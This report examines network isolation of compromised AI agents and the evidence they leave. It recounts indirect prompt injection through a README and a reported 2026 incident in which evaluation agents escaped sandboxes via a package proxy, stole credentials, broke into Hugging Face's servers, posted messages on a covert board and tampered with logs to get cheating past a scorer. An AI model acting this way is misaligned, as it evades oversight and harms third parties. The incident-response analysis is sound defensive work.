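# Selective network isolation of compromised AI agents: stopping data leaks while keeping the evidence

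## What a compromised agent is connected to, and what evidence it leaves

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the program carries it out with a tool, and the result goes back to the model. When an attacker has hijacked an agent, or the agent is acting outside its authorization, responders have to stop it from sending data out while keeping the record of what it did. Disconnecting the machine stops the data quickly but can ruin the record. With selective network isolation, a proposed middle course, responders block every connection except a short list (the allowlist) that the investigation or an essential service needs.

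Incident responders had to choose between stopping a leak and preserving evidence long before AI agents existed. *So You Think You've Been Compromised*, a fact sheet from NCCIC, the US government's cybersecurity coordination centre, advises against disconnecting a machine immediately, because doing so can alert the attacker and make responders lose the malware they need to study. NCCIC also warns that a machine left online may keep leaking data while the attacker moves to neighbouring machines, and it leaves the decision to the responders. Agents complicate that decision, because parts of an agent usually run on machines other than the one that triggered the alert.

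### How an agent works

The model takes in text and produces text, usually on the servers of the company that sells access to it. The harness is the program around the model that keeps the agent's loop running. In OpenAI's developer guide *Sandbox Agents*, the harness handles model calls, tool call routing, human approvals, tracing and the saved state of the run. Commands run in the sandbox, a container or virtual machine with its own files and shell. Tools are the actions available to the agent, such as running a command, editing a file, fetching a web page or sending an email.

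In each turn of the loop, the harness sends the model the instructions, the conversation so far and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final answer or a tool request, such as a shell command with its arguments. If it requests a tool, the harness has the command run, appends the output to the conversation and sends the longer text back to the model. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or refuses, or the budget runs out.

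The model has no network access of its own, so it can affect the outside world only through the harness or the sandbox. Stopping the model does not stop commands it has already started, so a script the agent launched in the background keeps running and using the network.

### Two kinds of compromise

Attackers usually hijack agents through text. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes a coding assistant with web access and a shell. The user asks it to find popular Python projects and set one up. An attacker has added a line to one project's README file telling the AI to download and run a program. The harness puts the README into the model's input along with everything else, the model treats the line as part of its task, and the shell runs the attacker's program. This is called indirect prompt injection. The attacker can do this without prior access to the machine,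 by putting text in a document the agent will read.

The other kind of compromise involves no attacker. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) reviews three incidents, disclosed by Anthropic, in which models working on a third party's hacking exercise reached the public internet and got into real organizations' systems. The prompt had described the setting as an offline simulation, but the environment had live internet access. Siddik also discusses the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face's production systems from an evaluation whose network access ran through an internal package proxy. He considers both records preliminary because they rest on the companies' own disclosures.

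The cause of an agent's risky behaviour hardly matters for containment at first. CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution*, a security vendor's account of its own set-up, describes using the same controls whether the behaviour comes from the model, from injected content or from a defect in the harness. But the evidence investigators need does depend on the cause. If the agent was hijacked, responders need the document that carried the instruction, and need to know what else has read it. If there was no attacker, they need the agent's instructions and whatever reasoning was recorded.

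### An example agent and its six connections

In this invented example, a company runs a coding agent and its harness in the same sandbox, and a developer has asked the agent to fix a bug in the billing software. An alert shows that the agent has read a 5 MB file of customer records, about five million characters of plain text, which it did not need for the fix. Nobody knows yet whether a hidden instruction caused it to read the file. The sandbox has six network connections.

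| Connection | Purpose | Internal or external | What stops if responders cut it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model service | Carries the agent's text to the model and brings back the next action | External | New decisions by the agent; commands already running continue |
| Log collector | Receives copies of the transcript and system logs | Internal | The copy of the record kept off the machine; the agent keeps working |
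| Package mirror | Supplies software libraries and fetches missing ones from public registries | Internal, with an onward path outside | Installation of new libraries |
| Internal code repository | Holds the company's source code and accepts the agent's changes | Internal | Fetching and submitting code; the local copy remains |
| DNS resolver | Turns names into numeric addresses and passes unknown names to outside servers | Internal, with an onward path outside | New connections by name; open connections and numeric addresses still work |
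| Web proxy | Forwards requests to outside websites and logs them | Internal, with an onward path outside | Access to the web |

Egress is all traffic that leaves the sandbox, whether internal or external. Internal traffic ends at systems the company controls, while external traffic reaches systems it does not control, either directly or through another service. This makes the middle category in the table harder to classify. Five of the six connections lead first to a company machine, so a firewall rule that checks only the next machine would allow all five as internal, but three of them can forward data outside the company.

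The model service is external, but the agent cannot work without it. CrowdStrike denies egress by default but lists the model's address as a typical exception. The harness has also already sent the provider any part of the customer file that it placed in the model's input. Because this transfer is a normal part of the loop, it is not exfiltration (an unauthorized transfer to an outside system), but it does put the data in more than one place before anyone responds.

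Responders also use a connection, the management channel, to send commands to the machine and collect evidence from it. This channel may run through the host underneath the sandbox, where it keeps working when the sandbox's network is blocked. But if it shares the sandbox's network, full isolation (blocking every connection the sandbox has) disconnects the responders as well as the agent.

### Where the loop runs

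Chase (2026), writing for the agent-software company LangChain, distinguishes agents that run inside the sandbox from agents that run on a server and call the sandbox as a tool. The example agent is the first kind. Mendral, a vendor, points out that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is too when a developer runs it on a laptop, because the same machine holds the files, runs the commands and sends the model calls.

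In that design, cutting off access to the model service halts the agent, provided the harness has no other route to a model. The harness sends its request, gets no reply and cannot take the next step, though any script already running is still a problem.

If the harness moves to another server, the same cut has to be made somewhere else, because the harness now has the connection to the model service and the sandbox no longer needs one. *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how Anthropic made this change with its hosted agents. The company first put the session record, the harness and the sandbox in a single container, and lost the session whenever the container failed. It then separated the three. The harness now calls the container like any other tool, sending a name and an input and getting back a string. If the container dies, the harness reports a tool error to the model, the model may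 retry, and the harness can start a new container from a standard recipe.

This is sensible engineering, but when a responder cuts off the sandbox, the agent may treat the cut as a fault and request a replacement. It may also be able to keep working without one. OpenAI's *Architecture*, a guide to its hosted agents, describes a harness that can call remote tools directly and run without a sandbox. If the example agent had that design and a mail tool, it could still email customer records it had already read, even with the sandbox offline. To stop this, responders would have to suspend the session at the harness and revoke the credentials behind the remote tools.

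Credentials are also a problem when the harness runs inside the sandbox. Anthropic notes that its original container held access tokens alongside model-written code, so an attacker only had to inject an instruction that got the model to read its own environment. With those tokens, the attacker could start new, unrestricted sessions elsewhere, which firewall rules on the first sandbox would not affect.

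Running the harness outside the sandbox preserves evidence better. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes the session as an append-only log of every model call, tool call and result, from which the whole run can be reconstructed. If the loop runs inside the container instead, "when the container dies, the run dies with it." Anthropic's engineers also found the single container hard to diagnose from outside, because a harness bug, a lost packet and a dead container all looked the same. Opening a shell inside meant entering a machine that often held user data. However, with the harness outside, responders have to cut access in several places instead of one. This separated design is spreading. Rivet's *Run Your Harness Outside the Sandbox* (2026), a vendor's post that favors the design, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Vercel, Cloudflare and Amp among the companies that had shipped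 it within a few months.

### What evidence the agent leaves

Investigators first collect volatile evidence, which disappears when a process ends or the machine loses power. *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (Brezinski and Killalea, 2002), a standard reference from the Internet Engineering Task Force, puts processor registers and cache first, followed by memory and the tables of processes and network routes, temporary files, the disk, and logs held on other machines. For the example agent, the list is as follows.

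| Evidence | What it can show | Where it lies | Volatile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Keys, unencrypted text, code that never touched the disk | Sandbox | Yes |
| Running processes | A script that the agent left working | Sandbox | Yes |
| Open connections | Which machines the sandbox is exchanging data with now | Sandbox | Yes, and each entry goes when its connection closes |
| Disk | Files the agent created, changed or gathered for sending | Sandbox | No, though deleting the container usually deletes it |
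| Transcript | Inputs, visible reasoning, tool calls and results | With the harness; copy at the log collector | No, once written |
| Tool-call records | Each command, its arguments, output and time | Transcript and harness logs | No, but some logs expire quickly |
| Proxy and DNS logs | Destinations and times of outside requests | Web proxy and DNS resolver | No |
| Provider's records | Requests, outputs and usage, as far as the provider logs them | Model provider | No, but the provider decides how long to keep them |

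The transcript has no real counterpart in an ordinary intrusion. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, studied OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant agent. They installed it in a virtual machine, had it perform a series of actions, copied the disk after each one and compared successive copies to see what it had left behind. Session transcripts were the richest single source of evidence. They record every tool call with the tool's name, its arguments and an identifier, and a matching entry gives the output, an error flag and the time. From these entries, responders could learn which command opened the customer file and what it returned.

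However, some of the evidence responders would want is missing. OpenClaw does not store the exact text that the model received at each step, so investigators have to reconstruct it from the transcript and from files that may have changed since. The model's reasoning is recorded only as far as its provider released it, which for several leading models means a summary. OpenClaw also keeps separate runtime logs, but each time it starts, it deletes log files older than 24 hours, so a responder who restarts the agent two days after the event to see what it does may erase the logs of the event. If the harness runs inside the sandbox, as in the example, the agent may be able to write to the disk that holds the transcript.

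Other harnesses keep much less. Gruber and Hilgert compare their results with an earlier study by Walker and colleagues of AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for running several agents together, where the conversation existed only in memory. Walker and colleagues recovered fragments of model responses from memory, but not consistently. Their network captures showed encrypted connections to OpenAI, which they did not try to decrypt. Switching off a machine that runs this kind of agent destroys the only local copy of the conversation. Gruber and Hilgert did not examine OpenClaw's memory or network traffic, so their study can't show how much a memory capture would add to a good transcript. NCCIC urges responders to capture memory in every case, because some malware erases every trace of itself except its running code.

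Records kept outside the sandbox are safer from both the agent and the responders. CrowdStrike uses a supervising process to write each network event and enforcement decision to an append-only log that the sandboxed agent cannot modify. The model provider may also hold records. Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026) note in *FALC*, a catalogue of the traces that AI systems leave, that companies usually monitor their systems' performance and their users' behaviour after deployment, and that investigators can use the resulting records. The company that runs the agent has to request these records from the provider, and should do so early.

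### Four positions

Responders can handle the example agent in one of four ways. The first is to cut every connection at once, because any connection left open may carry the customer file out. The second is to cut only external connections, so that the log collector and the responders' tools keep working. The third is to freeze the agent and save its memory and disk before changing anything on the network, because the change can destroy evidence. The fourth is to restrict the agent's traffic but let it run and watch it, because its next actions may reveal what it is trying to do and who, if anyone, is directing it.

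## The case for cutting every connection at once

In the first minutes of an incident, responders know little about what the agent did. To keep some connections open, they have to judge which ones are safe before they find out. A full cut doesn't require that judgement. It is also fast, which matters because the example agent could send the whole 5 MB customer file in under half a second at 100 megabits per second. A full cut also leaves the agent no connection to exploit, however good it is at finding weaknesses.

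*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026), a case study of agent incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, suggests a way to check whether responders are fast enough. They compare the shortest time in which an agent has caused harm with the time they need to raise an alert, decide and make the stop take effect. If the agent is faster, people reacting to alerts will always be too late, so something has to hold the action back before it happens.

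### What a full cut consists of

Responders can make a full cut in several ways and usually need more than one. One way is to end the run by stopping the harness and killing every process in the sandbox. This stops the agent from making further decisions and ends any script it left in the background, but it also destroys the volatile evidence. If the harness runs on another server, responders have to stop it there too.

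Detaching the network interface means removing the sandbox's virtual network card, using controls outside the sandbox. Programs inside keep running but can't send anything over the network. A firewall rule that denies all egress, set on the host or at the edge of the network, has much the same effect. This suits a company with thousands of sandboxes because one rule can cover them all, but the rule must leave no gaps and must sit where the agent can't change it.

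Responders also have to revoke the passwords, tokens and keys that the agent held or could have read, because a copied token keeps working elsewhere after the sandbox goes offline.

### OpenAI's response, June 27 to July 25, 2026

The fullest public record of partial and full network cuts against capable agents comes from OpenAI's incident with Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report describes agents working on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. The company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but they could reach Artifactory, an internal service that fetched software packages from outside. Agents exploited flaws in Artifactory to make it fetch other things and also used it as a message board.

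| Date (UTC) | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| June 26–27 | Gained administrator access to Artifactory; scanned the internal network | Traced an alert to an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
| July 4–6 | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Took it offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials, and had a rebuilt version online at 01:16 on July 6 |
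| July 7 | Began new test runs | Resumed cyber evaluations |
| July 8 | Reached the internet again at 00:06 | Did not detect it |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face's production systems | Did not detect it |
| July 19 | Took over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure | Received an alert at 12:03; began stopping runs at 17:37 |
| July 20 | Had lost their ExploitGym runs | Denied all workloads outbound access; blocked Artifactory and later removed it; linked the activity to Hugging Face |
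| July 23–25 | Had lost the remaining known runs of the main model | Reported that model family shut down on July 23; stopped all training and inference related to the main model on July 25 |

By June 27, the responders knew that agents were exchanging messages through Artifactory and using it to get into the network. The agents had gained administrator access only the evening before, and stopping the evaluation that day would have preceded the first confirmed run of their own code on Artifactory, on June 29. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* counts the decision not to stop it among several missed chances. In late May, another OpenAI team had seen an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet. OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", though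 its technical report of the same day uses "could" instead of "should".

On July 5 and 6, OpenAI cut only some of the agents' connections. It revoked credentials, removed a login that many sandboxes had shared, blocked the paths that agents were known to have exploited, and restricted the kinds of request they could send to Artifactory. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed on July 6. Agents then found a different flaw in the service and got out, about 47 hours after it had come online and no more than about a day after evaluations resumed.

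On July 9, an agent that had taken control of the virtual machine under its sandbox tried to connect directly to the internet. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the attempt, but the agent instead got out through Artifactory, which was an exception to the block.

Over the following days, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a foothold in one server process to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

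The strongest evidence for acting quickly comes from July 19, when more than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first stopped run. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool. They also took full control of a server and created a new administrator account. Cutting every connection at 12:03 and investigating afterwards would have prevented all of this, if the cut had reached every machine involved.

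That condition is hard to meet at OpenAI's scale. In the first hours of July 20, responders terminated six groups of containers that the agents had created, disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that had carried messages and removed 22 administrator accounts. OpenAI reported on July 23 that it had shut down all workloads using the main model's family, but on July 29 it found one more version with a little traffic, which it also shut down. A company can quickly cut off one sandbox, but it can cut off a fleet only as fast as it can find where its agents are running. OpenAI has since begun building tools that halt evaluations across the company by agent or task type.

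Most of this chronology relies on OpenAI's own account. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside research organizations METR and Redwood Research to examine only July 7 to 13. That period excludes the decision of June 27, the partial measures of July 5 and 6, and the blocking of outbound traffic on July 20.

### Credentials that outlive the network cut

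The same incident shows why exposed logins have to be revoked when an agent is isolated. On July 10 an agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins in a public dataset and posted them on the message board, where agents in other runs could pick them up. Isolating only that agent would have left the others able to use the logins.

A harder case began on July 13, when agents stole the signing key that Artifactory uses to mark its access tokens as genuine. On July 19, agents running on a different model found the stored key material in a part of Artifactory's cache that anyone could read, and used it to make themselves an administrator token. Responders can't revoke tokens that don't exist yet, so they have to replace the signing key, which makes the service reject every token made with the old one.

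A company also cannot revoke credentials that another company issued. On July 20, OpenAI had to ask Hugging Face to cancel logins that OpenAI had found in the agents' files. It learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while handling its own break-in. Willison (2026), summarizing OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment when OpenAI realized that it had caused the breach.

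Programs that an agent has started elsewhere also keep running after the cut. OpenAI's agents left a script on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new commands every five seconds. Disconnecting the agents would have stopped the supply of commands, but the script would have kept checking until Hugging Face removed it.

Raftari therefore recommends that any response plan combine credential revocation, isolation and the preservation of traces, and that each run have its own short-lived credentials. Responders can then revoke one agent's access without disrupting others. If many workloads share a login, as they did at OpenAI before July, responders would have good reason to hesitate, because revoking it would disrupt the other workloads too.

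### Do agents probe more when access is missing?

After the incident, OpenAI reviewed reasoning recorded during the training of the models involved. It found that they had increasingly learned to probe and exploit their environment, especially when tools or internet access they expected were missing or broken. In one case from May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive but had no internet access, so it tried to break into Artifactory to reach the files. Training rewarded some of these attempts, which made the model more likely to try again.

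This seems to favour a full cut, because a partial cut removes some connections from an agent that is still running and leaves it others to test. OpenAI saw the most probing in similar situations. Its main model had also trained during the weeks when there was an unintended way out through Artifactory. When OpenAI closed that route, agents looked for another one in Artifactory.

But an agent that keeps running after a full network cut has even less access, and it may tamper with the machine it runs on. OpenAI describes an agent in training that had to set the time on a post on a locally hosted social media site, but the interface had no control for doing so. The agent gave itself full administrator rights on its machine and used them to change the time. The finding is therefore a reason to end the run whichever connections responders cut, but it gives little reason to cut six connections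 rather than four.

It also may not apply to incident response at all. The agents in training lacked access from the start of their tasks, whereas a responder removes it partway through. OpenAI published a graph showing that probing rose during part of one training run, but it did not publish separate rates for agents with and without working access. There were other causes too. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents also joined the board more often when OpenAI let them reason for longer. In another case from May, an agent that did have internet access could not find a file it needed, so it tried a stranger's exposed login. Restoring access would not have helped that agent, because it was missing a file.

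The July escape shows that this partial cut was badly designed, but it doesn't show that every partial cut fails. The cut closed the flaws that responders had found but left Artifactory connected to both the agents and the internet. If OpenAI had stocked Artifactory with the necessary packages and removed its internet access, the agents would have needed another way out.

Still, the July 5 responders set the isolation boundary in the wrong place, even though they had evidence of an administrator-level compromise. The leaders of the response did not realize that agents were communicating across runs, although colleagues had seen the message board weeks earlier. This is the best argument for cutting every connection, because a full cut would have worked without that knowledge for as long as it stayed in place.

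How long the cut lasts matters as much as how many connections it covers. If OpenAI had cut every connection on July 5 and restarted the same evaluations with the same rebuilt service on July 7, the agents would probably still have escaped. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, a framework for far more catastrophic events, warns that lifting containment before removing the threat restores the conditions that existed before containment. Raftari would allow a restart only with evidence that responders have fixed the cause of the escape, not just the last flaw they noticed.

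### From an emergency cut to training offline

OpenAI blocked all outbound traffic on July 20 only temporarily, and later allowed connections to a short list of approved destinations. But it now normally trains its most advanced models without internet access, using a stored copy of the web instead. Campbell (2026) reported this change on October 23 in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

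According to an OpenAI statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), a model had already escaped the offline environment on September 20 through a DNS misconfiguration. A network can therefore have a way out even when its operators believe they have cut it off. Raftari advises measuring what a sandbox can reach before and during every run, rather than trusting anyone's description of it as offline.

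This time, OpenAI paused frontier training until October 1 and set teams of its own agents to search for more weaknesses. The agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding it from OpenAI's monitors, but they did break out of virtual machines and find hidden ways to communicate through shared hardware. OpenAI used these findings to strengthen its defences before resuming training. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI concludes that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models.

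Anthropic is less convinced about working offline. According to *OpenAI met sous cloche ses IA les plus avancées*, an article in the French trade publication Techniques de l'Ingénieur, it considers complex web research hard to simulate faithfully and training infrastructure difficult and costly to isolate. These are objections to permanent isolation, and they are much weaker against a cut that lasts a few hours while responders investigate.

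### The 30-minute rule and the cost of false alarms

Most alerts turn out to be harmless, so cutting every connection after each one would stop a great deal of legitimate work. OpenAI instead gives staff 30 minutes to investigate the most severe alerts. A system pages them at any hour, and if the security, safety and research teams cannot establish in that time that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the default from June 27, when the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it.

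The rule would probably have helped on July 19. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor picking up the activity, so the pause should come within an hour. The alert came at 12:03, so the pause would have been due by 13:03, an hour and forty minutes before the entry for the theft of the 956 secrets. This assumes that OpenAI would have rated the alert among the most severe. It also assumes that the rule would have covered an alert from an ordinary security tool, although OpenAI attached it to monitors that read the models' reasoning.

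A defender of the full cut would still object to the half hour, because the example agent could send the customer file thousands of times while the teams deliberate. OpenAI seems to agree in part. It is working on infrastructure that ends an evaluation when nobody answers the page, and its goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. It also estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is the company's own estimate, and it improved the monitors using what it learned from that incident.

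Whether to cut on an uncertain alert depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose a needless stop costs *C*, a leak that cutting would prevent costs *L*, and the alert is real with probability *p*. On average, letting the agent run costs *pL* and cutting it off costs (1 − *p*)*C*, so cutting is cheaper when *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *L*). If stopping a coding task costs 2,000 dollars and a leak of customer records costs a million, responders should cut on any alert with more than a 1 in 500 chance of being real. If the agent instead runs a service that loses 500,000 dollars each time it stops, the chance must exceed 1 in 3.

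So the objection is weak for a coding agent but serious for an agent that processes payments, for example. Companies can reduce *C* by making stops easy to reverse. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic stops for accidents, comparing them to the circuit-breakers that halt a stock market and allow it to reopen quickly, but prefers planned, step-by-step escalation against an AI system that deliberately resists control. Responders rarely know at the start whether they face an accident or deliberate resistance, and a quick, reversible stop gives them time to find out.

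The actual harm from false alarms is harder to judge. Right after the July incident, OpenAI paused frontier-model runs that could execute code in its research clusters, and it said that meeting its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". But this disruption followed a real escape. Neither of OpenAI's August reports on the incident gives the 30-minute rule's false-alarm rate, so outsiders can't tell how often the rule stops harmless work. Raftari proposes measuring the harm from false stops alongside the number of missed events, and setting the thresholds before a run begins.

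### The example agent under a full cut

In the example, responders would stop the harness, kill the sandbox's processes and detach its network interface, which would cut all six connections at once. They would not have to decide whether the package mirror, which belongs to the company and looks internal, is safe. OpenAI's agents escaped through a similar service in July and through a DNS fault in September, and the example sandbox has both a package mirror and a DNS resolver.

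At the same time, someone else revokes the agent's logins to the code repository and the package mirror, its key for the model service, and any password in the billing software's settings, without waiting to learn which of these the agent read. If the agent had already sent a token out, only the services that accept the token can block its use, and their logs may show whether anyone has tried it.

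If the alert proves false, the developer has lost a few hours on a bug fix. Cutting only external connections would cause the same delay, because the agent would lose the model service and could not take another step. Unlike the narrower cut, the full cut also closes the connection to the log collector, and sometimes the management channel, so any records that had not yet left the sandbox stay on a machine that the agent may have been able to alter.

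## The case for cutting only outside connections

Stolen data has to leave the company before an outsider can use it, and much of the evidence about the theft travels between the company's own machines. A defender of this position would therefore cut only the outside connections, arguing that cutting the internal ones too would add no protection and would greatly hinder the investigation.

Responders also need that evidence to finish containing the incident. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), the current guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, warns that a superficial search for other affected machines may let the incident continue on them indefinitely. Course slides from Washington State University (2022) warn that containing an incident too early can leave responders thinking they have removed an adversary who is still inside.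 OpenAI's responders made a similar mistake with Artifactory on July 5.

The workable version of this position is selective isolation, with only a few internal connections on the allowlist. Cutting only outside connections would leave every internal connection open, which would be reckless after what happened with Artifactory.

### What a full cut costs the investigation

Cisco's *Asset Isolation*, a manual page for a forensics product, warns that responders can't collect evidence remotely from a machine they have disconnected completely. They can also lose four other things by disconnecting it completely.

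| Loss | Can preparation prevent it? | Does selective isolation prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| New log entries stop reaching the collector | Mostly, by sending logs constantly and recording from the host | Yes |
| Responders can't copy memory and disk remotely | Yes for a sandbox, through its host; rarely for a laptop | Yes |
| Open connections close before anyone records their far ends | Yes, with connection logs kept outside the sandbox | No |
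| Destinations the agent has not yet contacted stay unknown | Partly, by recording refused attempts | Partly, in the same way |
| The platform deletes a sandbox that seems broken | Yes, by turning off automatic deletion | Only if health checks still get through |

NIST advises companies to send log data constantly to a few log servers. A company that does this loses only the entries written after the network is cut and any not yet sent. The unsent entries may matter a lot, because they cover the agent's last seconds online. A recorder on the host underneath the sandbox avoids this loss, because it doesn't use the sandbox's network.

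Losing remote collection is the most serious problem when the compromised agent is a coding agent on a developer's laptop. A sandbox runs on a host that can copy its memory and disk, but a laptop usually has no such host, and the responders' tools reach it over the network they are about to cut. After a full cut, someone has to go to the laptop in person, and some evidence may be gone before they arrive. A credential-stealing program from August 2026, described below, erases its own files after 24 hours.

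Selective isolation also loses the remote ends of open connections, so preserving them is a weaker argument for it. Cisco's product immediately drops every existing connection when it isolates a machine. Responders therefore have to rely on existing firewall or proxy logs, or save the list of connections before they change the network.

Destinations the agent has not yet contacted are harder to discover. Suppose it left a script that will send the customer file to an outside address at midnight. If responders have removed the network interface, the script fails and leaves no network trace, whereas a firewall rule on the host can record the blocked attempt. NIST's *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* (2012), which the 2025 guidance replaced, recommends a packet sniffer, a program that copies network traffic, as the fastest way to fill gaps in the record of a network incident. A sniffer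 on the host could capture the name the script tried to look up, even if the lookup failed. But if the script has to get its next address from an outside server, no form of isolation will reveal that address.

Finally, a full cut can cause the platform to replace a working sandbox, because many platforms regularly send each sandbox a health check and replace any that fail to answer. Other platforms delete every sandbox when its job ends. Securonix, a security vendor, says that build machines reset after each job, which destroys any service installed during the job. Keeping the health check connected would not prevent this, because the agent's job may end as soon as it loses the model service. Responders have to turn off deletion first, whichever connections they cut.

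A well-prepared company can therefore cut a sandbox off completely and lose little evidence. The case for selective isolation is strongest for laptops and other machines that responders can reach only over the network, and for companies that haven't prepared.

### Programs that react to being cut off

In RFC 3227, an older set of guidelines, Brezinski and Killalea warn that disconnecting or filtering a machine may trigger a "deadman switch", a program that detects that the machine is offline and wipes the evidence. *Collecting Electronic Evidence After a System Compromise*, a training paper from the same period, gives the same warning. NIST's 2012 guide describes how such a program might ping another machine at intervals, then overwrite or encrypt everything on the disk when responders disconnect the host and the pings fail.

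This argument against the full cut applies almost equally to a selective one. Brezinski and Killalea mention filtering as well as disconnecting, and they still tell responders to remove outside access before collecting evidence. If the program pings an attacker's server on the internet, either kind of cut will trigger it. Selective isolation helps only if the program checks a machine that responders have left reachable.

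In November 2025, GitLab (2025) found a switch like this in a worm spreading through npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. The worm sent stolen credentials to GitHub, a code-hosting site, and used npm to infect more packages. If it lost access to both, it tried to delete the user's files and overwrite them beyond recovery. GitLab mainly feared that GitHub or npm would trigger the deletion on thousands of infected machines at once by deleting the worm's repositories or revoking its tokens. But cutting the network might also trigger it on a machine without an npm token, because the code GitLab published starts the deletion when the worm can't get into GitHub and finds no npm token.

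Later versions reacted to losing a credential. Akamai describes one from May 2026 that wiped the user's home directory if anyone revoked the stolen token. Infinum, a software company that dealt with an infection, reports in *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine* that the program checked the token every 60 seconds.

*Don't Revoke That Token Yet* (Marinho, 2026) analyses a worm from August that also checks GitHub every minute. If GitHub replies with an error in the 400 range, the usual sign of a refused request, the worm runs a command that the attacker can change remotely. If the machine is offline, the worm gets no reply and doesn't run the command. Marinho therefore advises isolating the machine, saving the evidence, removing the worm and only then revoking the token.

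This conflicts with the plan for a full cut, in which someone revokes the example agent's logins while a colleague cuts the network. If the revocation takes effect first, the worm may detect it. Responders can avoid this by confirming that the machine is offline before they revoke anything. Waiting until the machine is clean, as Marinho recommends, leaves the stolen token usable elsewhere. Waiting seems worth that risk mainly when other infected machines may be checking the same token.

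Against this worm, a selective cut needs more care than a full one. If responders leave the web proxy reachable so that it can log refused requests, the proxy may return its own error in the 400 range. The worm could treat that error as a refusal from GitHub, depending on how it processes the reply. Responders can avoid this risk, which Marinho's article does not discuss, with a firewall rule that drops the traffic without replying.

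These programs are conventional malware, but an AI agent can start the August worm. The attacker put startup commands in the settings of Claude Code and a popular code editor, so opening an infected project folder ran the worm. The example agent could become infected the same way.

Nobody appears to have documented an AI agent setting its own dead man's switch. The closest evidence comes from the Hugging Face incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents tried to tamper with logs as part of an effort to make the test's scorer accept their cheating. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes an agent that decided against deleting or rebooting Hugging Face's infrastructure because of "huge ethical risks", though it kept using the access it had gained. Neither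 case was a reaction to isolation. An agent also needs its model to decide how to react. If responders cut the model service along with the other outside connections, only a script the agent had already started could destroy anything.

### What NIST advises

NIST's 2012 guide lists six criteria for choosing a containment strategy:

- the potential damage and theft
- the need to preserve evidence
- the availability of services
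- the time and resources the strategy requires
- its effectiveness, including whether it contains the incident partly or fully
- how long it will stay in place

The guide doesn't rank them. AWS's *Containment*, part of the cloud provider's incident response guide, still cites this list.

The 2025 revision has a looser list of suggested criteria: the type of incident, the duration of the measure, and risk factors such as the importance of the machine, the effect on data and what responders know about the attacker. It no longer lists evidence preservation there, but in a separate entry it tells companies to collect and retain evidence. In another, it advises responders to balance a quick recovery against a more thorough investigation.

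The current guidance doesn't specify whether isolation should be full or selective. Its examples of automatic containment include moving a compromised machine to an isolated network for repair, which leaves some connections open, and halting an infected container, which stops everything in it. According to the guidance, responders choose more easily and quickly when they already have criteria and procedures. This advice matters more for agents than it did for most earlier incidents because agents act so quickly.

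### Selective isolation in existing products

Many companies already have a form of selective isolation in their endpoint security software, which runs a monitoring program on each laptop or server. Microsoft added the option to Defender for Endpoint in June 2025. *Maintain connectivity for essential services with selective network isolation* (amibarayev, 2025) describes two modes. Under full isolation, customers can't set exceptions. Selective isolation lets administrators exclude particular devices, processes, addresses or services, for example so that a repair tool can still reach the machine. According to the post, any exclusion weakens the isolation.

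Even Microsoft's full isolation keeps the connection to Defender open, so responders can still command the machine and collect evidence from it. For a Defender customer, the choice between full and selective isolation is therefore only about whether to allow further exceptions. Full isolation blocks internal and external connections alike, and the one it leaves open is external because it leads to Microsoft's cloud.

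Microsoft has since automated the process. It reports on its security blog that Defender isolated a laptop or desktop at the sales company QNET 128 seconds after the first alert. The decision took 102 of those seconds and the isolation itself only 12. This is Microsoft's own account of a success, and the attack was ordinary malware. At 100 megabits per second, the example agent could send the customer file about 320 times in 128 seconds. The isolation also ends automatically, to limit disruption to the business. For a compromised agent, responders would have to make sure that it did not end before they had removed the cause.

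Cisco's product works similarly but lets administrators write allowlists by address and port or by process. On supported systems, these exceptions apply to traffic in both directions. Cisco says an attacker can't detect the investigation while the machine is isolated. That may be true of an outsider, but a script on the machine can notice that its connections have failed. It can also delete files, because the isolation only restricts the network.

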